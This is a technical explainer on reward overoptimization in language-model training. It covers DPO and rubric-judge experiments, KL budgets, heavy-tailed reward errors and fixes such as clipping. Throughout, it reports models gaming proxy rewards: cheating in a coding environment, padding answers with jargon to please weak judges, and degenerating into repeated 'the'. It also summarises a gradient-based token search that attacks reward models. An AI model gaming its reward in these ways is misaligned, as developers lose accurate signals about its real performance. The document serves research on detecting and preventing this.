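Many developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they rearrange the formula for the penalized optimum so that a response's implied reward is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's, where β is again the penalty coefficient. They then train the policy on preference pairs so that these implied rewards predict which response was preferred. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use different loss functions.

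Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of the penalty coefficient. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under the looser settings, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO drifted less than the other methods at the same coefficient and was less prone to decline. Ordinary training statistics were poor predictors of this decline. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no correlation with win rate.

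Model size mattered here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately, while the largest controlled its KL best. One likely reason is that a direct method uses the policy as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The choice between these two matters for a loose budget, because at four times the peak KL, 61% of the gain remains under the reinforcement learning formula and none under the quadratic in √KL.

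An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how true reward can start to decline without a reward model to exploit. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one in which a rater preferred the first response to the second and one in which a rater preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two responses have equal implied rewards. A policy that gives each of them 50% probability achieves this, but so does a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible responses, so the loss leaves much of the policy's behavior undetermined.

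### Stronger judges and correct answers

More recent experiments test rewards that developers now use for open-ended tasks. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks a response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a much more expensive one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used physician-written rubrics to grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

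Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. A constant bias in the stronger judge could not explain this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors that change along with the policy could explain it.

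The quality of the training judge strongly affects whether true reward keeps rising with the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and with a stronger one, then compared each judge's decisions with those of three frontier models. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge run was still improving at the end of training.

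Even that improvement depends on which measure stands in for true reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked frontier judges for an overall verdict without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A peak in gold reward therefore shows only where one stand-in for true reward is highest, and a validator needs to know what that measure leaves out.

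Tasks with known answers avoid this difficulty, and they show that true reward may not rise at all. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while proxy reward rose and the logged KL went from about 0.001 to 0.007. If the logged KL is a per-token average, the final value amounts to 3.6 nats for a 500-token answer, which is not small. The 84-question sample is small, but a comparison on 320 questions before and after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4, while its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

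*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a test environment in which researchers can tell real solutions from cheating. When models began to cheat, true reward stopped rising in two of them and fell in two others. All these rubric and cheating experiments plot true reward against training steps, so a validator would also need the KL at each step to turn the peaks in true reward into a KL budget for another run.

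### Human ratings

Curves with human judgments as the true measure are rare, and the best recent ones cover very little optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They took one rater's scores, or those of an AI judge, as the proxy, and the other people's ratings as the true reward. They then shifted weight towards items with high proxy scores, following the formula for the penalized optimum, and computed how the average human rating changed. Close to the starting point,

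gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

The first term equals √(2 × KL) × correlation × σ, where the correlation is between proxy and human ratings and σ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. This is the square-root law scaled down for an imperfect proxy. At a correlation of 0.5, the first 0.1 nats raise the average human rating by about 0.22 standard deviations. B corrects for changes in the relation between proxy and human ratings as weight moves to high scores, and a negative B means that gains are starting to level off.

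Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. For the summaries with human proxies, the average error at 0.1 nats was 0.017 rating points, compared with an average gain of 0.215. The error was 0.031 when they used only the first term.

With a negative B, this has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, since KL is d². The derivation holds only for small KL, and the main tests stop at 0.1 nats, so they don't justify extrapolating to a peak. Even best-of-n with two candidates uses more than that, about 0.19 nats. Actual training may also gain less than the formula predicts. In a DPO run at about 0.04 nats, the gain was half of what the ideal optimum would give at the same KL, though the true measure was another reward model. There is direct human evidence for the start of the rise, but almost everything known about the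 peak comes from AI models standing in for human judges.

### When the curve turns down

True reward does not always peak and then fall when an imperfect proxy is optimized harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so optimizing it harder can't lower true reward.

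Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals gold reward plus independent random noise. If gold reward and noise are both Gaussian with equal variance, gold reward rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. Because gold reward keeps rising in this case, they explain the declines they measured by relationships that don't hold outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better only up to a certain length, but a reward model could learn that longer is always better.

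An identity that Choi and colleagues use makes this precise. For the penalized optimum on a single prompt, each extra nat of KL adds β points of proxy reward, where β is the penalty coefficient. It changes true reward by

β × (covariance of true and proxy reward) / (variance of proxy reward)

with both quantities computed over the current policy's responses. The fraction is the slope of the best straight line through a plot of true reward against proxy reward. True reward stops rising when that line is flat, and falls when higher-scoring responses are worse on average. In the earlier example with fabricated sources, this happens at 0.16 nats, when the policy fabricates less than 2% of the time. A good correlation on the reference model's responses does not rule this out, because training changes which responses count.

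Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible courses for true reward under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, steady decline, and a fall and then a rise. They state a theorem that any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one turning point. If this were so, developers who saw true reward peak and then fall would know that the peak was the best setting.

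The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that responses in the lower half of proxy scores are bad (true reward 0), those from the median to the 98th percentile are good (true reward 1), the next 1.95% are bad, and the top 0.05% are good. The average true reward of best-of-n is then:

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 |

The conclusion does hold if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This may well be common. In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy matched true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower true reward, and true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell once. A developer who relies on a single peak is making an assumption about the reward model and should state it.

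### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing which prompt will come up, and a policy with at most K nats of KL from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards. The gain in true reward then satisfies

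gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the square-root law. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best relevant response in the data, and the largest of m Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. The bound adds 1 inside the logarithm to cover prompts with no relevant response in the data.

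Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more drift can't raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K close to log(pM). With a smaller budget, developers miss possible improvement, and with a larger one they risk overoptimization. The table shows where the ceiling stops rising for two values of M and two of p.

| Comparisons (M) | p | log(1 + 2pM), in nats | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
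| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 4.9σ |

The advised log(pM) is about 0.7 nats lower in each row. Multiplying either the amount of data or p by 100 supports only about 4.6 more nats. The rule is hard to use because nobody can directly measure p, which describes how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized quantity. A developer whose guess for p is wrong by a factor of 100 will be off by about 4.6 nats.

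The ceiling is also higher than what the paper proves developers can reach. The construction that comes close to the bound compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, and it stops providing useful information at about log(p√(2M)) nats. For a million comparisons and p = 0.1, this is 5.0 nats, while the ceiling is 12.2. The rule is a much better guide to how the budget should grow with data than to how large it should be.

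Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts but keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each (about 8 nats of KL divergence), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

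For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The result held when an approximation of the penalized optimum replaced best-of-n and, somewhat less tightly, when noise changed a third of the labels. Growth with the logarithm of the data is therefore well supported in this setting. Growth with the square root of the logarithm is less certain, because a line in log M did about as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy labels. The tests on the larger proxies with clean labels favoured the square root.

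These fits concern the height of the peak and do not test whether it comes at K = log(pM), and the fitted constants absorb p. The team also found each peak by looking at gold reward, which a developer can't do. The theory assumes Gaussian rewards. The gold scores were visibly skewed on the four prompts the team examined, but the scaling still held. The team used no human-labelled comparisons and trained no policy. The paper names human preferences and policy training as natural next tests.

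### Why the theory gives a plateau

The upper bound levels off at large K, whereas gold reward falls in many experiments. Both can be true because an upper bound doesn't limit how far below it a policy can end up. But the paper also proves that some policies stay near the bound however large K becomes, and the proxy used in that proof explains why the experiments differ.

If the proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparison data, then expected proxy reward equals expected true reward for any policy that uses only the data and the prompt. A response that appears in no comparison gets the average score, because nothing is known about it. A larger budget gives the optimizer more policies to choose from, so the best expected proxy reward can't go down, and neither can expected true reward. Both level off once the optimizer has used all the information in the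 data.

Trained reward models score unfamiliar responses by extrapolation, and some of those scores are far too high. Suppose a well-tested response has a true reward of 1 and a score of 1, while an untested one has an expected true reward of 0 but a score of 2. An ideal proxy, which scores responses by their expected true reward, would give the untested response 0, and optimization would not favour it. With the trained reward model, optimization favours the untested response more strongly as the budget grows, and true reward falls.

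Too little data can explain why true reward stops improving, but a decline means the proxy overrates some of the responses that optimization favours. Better data coverage or more cautious scoring of unfamiliar responses could turn a decline into a plateau, which may partly explain why larger reward models and stronger judges did better in the experiments. Beyond a budget of roughly log(pM), the data can't support further improvement, but optimizing against a particular reward model may start to lower true reward well before that point, so developers still need a measured curve of true reward for the reward model they actually used.

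## Why can a KL penalty fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

The square-root law limits how much average proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence from the reference model, but only if extreme scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. No penalty coefficient or KL budget above zero rules these policies out.

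### Why the exponential is the dividing line

Let T(x) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above x. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if

exp(sx) × T(x) → ∞ as x grows, for every positive s

In other words, T(x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and lognormal distributions (those of variables whose logarithm is Gaussian) are heavy-tailed. Gaussian, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

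The definition matters because of what it costs to make rare events common. To raise the average score by about c, a policy can choose a high threshold t and give the responses above it a total probability of c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log(1/T(t))

For a Gaussian score with σ = 1, log(1/T(t)) is about t²/2, so the KL divergence is about ct/2 and rises with the threshold. For an exponential score with T(t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence approaches c, or one nat per point. For a heavy-tailed score, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

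### Fifteen points for 0.02 nats

By Theorem 1 in the paper, any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean can be changed into one with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The construction multiplies the probability of every outcome above a threshold t by the same factor, so that their total probability is c/t, and scales down the probabilities of all other outcomes by another factor.

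Suppose the proxy reward follows a Pareto distribution with T(x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation about 0.87. Outcomes above t average 1.5t, so the gain is about 1.5c. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference model | Share above t, new policy | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Most a Gaussian with σ = 1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
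| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 |

The gain can also be much larger. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of one billion, 0.00005 nats buys 1,500 points.

Increasing the penalty coefficient, β, doesn't solve the problem. At β = 100, the policy in the third row still gains 15 points and incurs a penalty of only 2. With a Pareto reward, exp(reward/β) eventually grows faster than the power-law tail shrinks, whatever the value of β. The normalizing total, Z, in the formula for the penalized optimum is therefore infinite, so the formula defines no policy and the penalized objective has no maximum.

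By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that if the score is light-tailed, a bounded KL means a bounded mean score, and the gain goes to zero with the KL. For gains, this follows from the entropy inequality behind the square-root law. That inequality gives a finite limit as long as the average of exp(s × score) under the reference model is finite for some positive s, which a light upper tail guarantees. Guarantees for more realistic training rely on similar premises. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, a 2026 paper on penalized learning with an imperfect reward model, assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

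### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers. Theorem 3 extends it to language models, which choose tokens, using the facts that appending a token has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can then produce any distribution over finished responses by picking each next token with the probability that the distribution implies, given the text so far.

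The construction then carries over. It multiplies the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL over whole responses equals the KL between the two distributions of scores. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose tools or users reply unpredictably, because the agent can't choose their replies.

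Corollary 1 applies when true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Policies with KL divergence from the reference model close to zero can then have arbitrarily high proxy reward, while their true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

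The outcome can be milder than the name suggests. In the third row of the table, the policy behaves like the reference model on 999 responses out of 1,000, so if the other response is just useless, users would hardly notice. The developers would not get the improvement they trained for, though they would see a large gain in reward at almost no KL in the logs.

However, the corollary does not limit how far average true reward can fall. If the reference model's true reward has a heavy lower tail because extremely harmful responses are not rare enough, the same construction applied to that tail gives policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and very low average true reward. Training would favor these policies only if the proxy overrated the harmful responses.

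### When errors do no harm

Theorem 4 assumes that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, that the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the average true reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

The theorem needs repair. Its formal statement omits the requirement, included in the surrounding text, that the error be independent of true reward. The printed proof is also circular, because it splits responses at the median proxy reward, derives an inequality with half the average true reward on the right-hand side, and then assumes that this term is infinite, which is the result to be proved.

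With independence, there is a much shorter argument. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by

exp((true reward + error)/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β)

The two parts are independent under the reference model and the factor splits in the same way, so the parts remain independent under the optimum. True reward therefore has the same distribution as it would if the developers had trained on true reward at the same β. As β falls, that distribution moves towards the highest true rewards available.

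This argument requires the average of exp(error/β) to be finite at every β. Gaussian errors meet this condition, but exponential errors do not, even though the paper's definition counts them as light-tailed. If the error's tail is exp(−λx), the average is infinite when β is 1/λ or less, and the penalty then fails as it does for a power law.

Independent Gaussian errors still increase the KL divergence needed for a given gain in true reward. If the true reward has standard deviation 1 and the error has standard deviation 2, then at β = 1 the proxy reward rises by 5 points and the true reward by 1, with a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. Training on the true reward would produce the same 1-point gain with 0.5 nats. This agrees with the first term of the formula from Choi and colleagues, in which the correlation between proxy and true reward scales down the gain.

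### Accepting only high scores

Kwa and colleagues also considered a simple form of optimization without a KL penalty, which draws responses from the reference model and accepts only those with a proxy reward above a threshold t. They studied how average true reward changes as t rises, again assuming that errors are independent of true reward.

Theorem 5 assumes that errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two independent errors is almost always due to one of them alone. It also assumes that true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter upper tail than the error. Under these conditions, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the reference model's average in the limit, so selection does not improve it.

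The proof divides the possible values of true reward into four ranges. Very low values are too rare to matter. Over a wide middle range, the tail of the error is so flat that the chance of passing the threshold hardly depends on true reward. In the third range, a response would need both a moderately high true reward and a moderately high error to pass, which is much less likely than one enormous error. In the top range, true reward would have to reach the threshold almost on its own, which is even rarer because true reward has a lighter tail.

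The argument depends on how flat the tail is. If the threshold is set so that only one error in a billion exceeds it, the threshold for the Pareto error is 1,000, and a response with two extra points of true reward is only 0.6% more likely to pass. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, the threshold is about 6, and a response with two extra points is about 32,000 times as likely to pass.

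Theorem 6 covers very light tails, for which T(t + 1)/T(t) goes to zero. Average true reward then rises without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit. An exponential error doesn't qualify because that ratio is constant. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied exponential error with a true goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They found that once selection is strict enough, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected items is exactly zero, and stricter selection neither helps nor hurts.

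With power-law errors, they found that as selection tightens, the goal rises, falls, and finally returns to the average it has without selection, in agreement with Theorem 5. They derived a rough warning that selecting a share of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is about 14%. Selecting the top share a uses log(1/a) nats, so selecting the top 14% uses only about 2 nats. The warning depends on the goal being bounded. When the goal also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the goal in one of their examples began to fall only when about one candidate in four million was selected, or at 15 nats.

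### Light tails are not enough

The least realistic premise in the positive results is that reward errors are independent of true quality. Under this premise, for instance, a reward model would overrate fabricated answers no more often than sound ones. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably violate independence, and they give a counterexample showing that the results can fail under one natural weaker assumption.

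Suppose true reward follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The proxy adds a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a mediocre response with a large error, so selecting for high proxy reward favours mediocre responses.

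The limiting average true reward is 1, not 0 as the paper states. Noisy responses with slightly higher true reward need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. With a Gaussian tail, this means that as the threshold rises, nearly all the noisy responses that reach it have true rewards near the top of their range. The average is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and approaches 1 at higher thresholds. The counterexample still works, because under Theorem 6 true reward would grow without limit. The result is worse if the noisy responses are instead those with true rewards between −3 and −2, since the limit is then −2, well below the reference model's average of 0.

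Similar failures occur in more familiar settings. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. They assumed that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a Gaussian distribution. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then becomes steadily less accurate, approaching zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

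log n = (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)

With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.4 in the standard deviations, this happens at about 23 candidates, or 2.2 nats. (The formula marks the crossover between the two maxima, and accuracy may peak at a different n.)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, another 2026 paper, gives an example with two kinds of output. In it, penalized training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive.

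When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward, the true reward can fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a heavier tail when the true reward is lower. Ordinary checks of bias and variance would not reveal the problem. As selection becomes stricter, the worst items increasingly dominate the selection, and the average true reward goes to minus infinity.

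Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably also explains the falling gold reward in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The open reward models that Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed, though they allow that OpenAI's may have had heavier tails. A validator who receives convincing evidence of light tails should therefore still ask for a measured curve of true reward.

### Would training find such a policy?

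Theorems 1 and 3 prove that certain policies exist, but not that training would reach them. In the third row of the table, the reference model gives one of the decisive responses once in a trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning reinforces what the model samples, so a run that starts at the reference model would probably never produce one. The first row is a more realistic threat, because a one-in-a-million response could turn up in a large training run, and making it common enough to gain 15 points requires a KL divergence of only about one nat.

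Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty and a heavy-tailed reward, it is more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow without limit than that KL shrinks to zero. If both grow, true reward might rise. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL, or a controller that steers KL towards a target. A policy at its cap can raise proxy reward by cheating more often, by cheating more severely, or by improving its ordinary responses, and each of these uses some of the limited KL that the cap allows.

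In the Pareto example, suppose the policy already gives responses above 10,000 one time in a thousand. Giving them more often would add proxy reward at a rate of about 700 points per nat. If ordinary quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and already uses half a nat, improving it further would add reward at a rate of only one point per nat. An optimizer at its KL cap would therefore give up quality in order to cheat more often.

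Two experiments with artificially heavy tails show that optimization can go wrong in this way. In the first, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. True reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so its correlation with the proxy was about 0.89. With Gaussian errors, true reward kept rising. With lognormal errors and errors from Student's t-distribution (which has power-law tails), it rose and then began to fall. In five of six cases, the fall began at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, which is a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats. With an even heavier-tailed error that has infinite variance, true reward never rose much above its starting point.

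The second experiment trained a real language model, Pythia 1B. A reward model's score served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive penalty targeted a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. A controller like the one used by Ziegler and colleagues, which raises β by at most 2% per update, would need more than 1,000 updates to raise β a billionfold.

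The evidence from this run is mainly sample responses, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how true reward varied with KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) plot that relationship in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and tracked the scores of a stronger reward model as the gold reward. To make the tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign.

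With these transformed rewards and a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the model drifted. The transformation doesn't change the ranking of responses, so the original and transformed rewards would agree with human preferences equally often. A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs therefore can't be used to tell how heavy its tails are. But the transformation also stretches the scale of the rewards while β stays at 1, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward, so tail shape may not explain the whole difference. Limits that penalize large probability ratios more than KL does gave steadier results.

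Developers can sometimes detect this failure in training logs. A rare response must score enormously to raise average reward substantially, so if one occurs in training, it will stand out in a log of the highest rewards. It would not stand out in a log of average KL, because 0.02 nats looks like a model that has barely changed. A validator should therefore ask to see the highest-scoring responses from each stage of training. This check would not catch a model that can work out how the reward is computed and produce such a response for the first time after deployment.

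### The tails of real reward models

A model with a finite context can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. This is reasonable because a very high maximum does little to limit the gain. With a range R of 20,000 points, the limit for bounded rewards, R√(K/2), still allows a gain of 2,000 points at a KL divergence K of 0.02 nats.

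The team tested whether two real reward models have such tails, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, had written from random openings.

They examined the tail of the scores with Q–Q plots and plots of the Hill estimator. A Q–Q plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected at the same ranks under a chosen distribution. If that distribution is exponential, the plot curves upwards when the scores have a heavy upper tail and downwards when their tail is lighter than exponential. The Hill estimator divides each score above a threshold by the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows a power law x⁻ᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a as the threshold rises.

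| Reward model | Texts | Q–Q plots | Hill estimator | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal | Not reported | Light-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama 2 | Close to normal, bends down against the exponential | Does not settle | Light-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier than normal, one outlier against the exponential | About 0.20 at high values | Ambiguous |

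Kwa and colleagues consider a Hill estimate of 0.20 consistent with light tails, although taken literally it means a tail of x⁻⁵, which is heavy enough for Theorem 1. There are good reasons not to take it literally. *SHIFT*, a 2026 statistics paper, points out that the estimator returns a number even for bounded tails. The top 5% of a standard Gaussian, which has light tails, would give about 0.21 on average, and the top 1% about 0.13. Adding a constant to every reward score also changes the estimate, because it changes the ratios between scores, without changing which responses are preferred.

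*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou fitted tail shapes to toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index (the quantity the Hill estimator measures) by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the tails looked light after a transformation removed the bounds. Two models appeared to differ at only one of five thresholds.

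Zhou notes that the rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart* had no upper bound, so the second problem doesn't arise there, and considers the paper's conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Sample size still limits how precisely the tail index can be estimated. Its standard error is about (1 + index)/√m, where m is the number of scores above the threshold. For a light tail in a sample of 16,000, that is about 0.08 using the top 1% (160 scores) and 0.25 using the top 0.1% (16 scores).

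Later measurements also suggest light tails, although they are less systematic. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial solutions to a maths problem. The upper tails are close to those of a truncated Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues observe that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

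All these measurements concern the proxy reward. A light-tailed proxy suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed, because a heavy tail in the error could cancel a heavy tail in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unusual.

Random sampling also can't rule out a heavy tail that begins with a rare exploit. If the reference model's scores followed the Pareto distribution from the table, a sample of 30,000 would typically include a score above 30, which would clearly distinguish the distribution from a Gaussian. But if one response in a million uses an exploit that earns an enormous reward, a sample of that size has only a 3% chance of including such a response.

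The team therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. This method repeatedly swaps tokens to raise a target score, and is used to find inputs that get round a chatbot's safety training. The best sequence it found scored 2.24 on Starling, but its log probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama 2 would have a KL divergence from Llama 2 of about 13.35 nats.

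The paper reports the resulting gain in reward as 0.02571, but the expression it prints, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals about 0.019. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the reported figure, so the base model's average reward was probably −0.3329. Either way, the gain is very small for the KL divergence it requires. A single response offsets its KL penalty only if its reward advantage divided by β is at least about as large as its negative log-probability under the base model, here 1,340 nats. On Starling's reward scale, β would have to be below about 0.002.

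This search was fairly weak, with 1,000 iterations, and the team acknowledges that a stronger method might find higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger method, training a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with token sequences that need not form meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became markedly heavier than a Gaussian's. The scores from the attacked model kept rising, while those from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

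Their tail plots compare the rewards only with a Gaussian, so they don't establish a heavy tail in the strict sense. The attack also had unusual access, since the reward model received raw tokens and no prompt. But the result suggests that the tail can change as training exploits the reward model. Developers who measure tails only on the reference model's outputs should measure them again on the trained model's outputs.

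### Clipping the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. If no response can score above a fixed maximum, the construction in Theorem 1 stops working once the threshold reaches that maximum. In research on Atari games, developers have long limited rewards, commonly by clipping changes in score to the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping would have prevented the runaway rewards in their Pythia experiment.

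They also give the main objection to clipping, which is that it creates a new error when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Their example is an agent that trades stocks for profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. It loses about 9 a day on average. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, its average is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

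Clipping only from above avoids this mistake. The ruinous strategy keeps its average of −9, and the cap still prevents unlimited proxy reward, which depends only on the upper tail. However, the agent undervalues rare large gains, so it errs on the side of caution.

If developers apply a bounded function to the average reward instead of to each response's reward, the problem gets worse, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A policy can bring the bounded average close to its maximum through a few extreme responses while barely increasing the KL divergence from the reference model. After that, the best way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence further, which returns true reward to the reference model's level.

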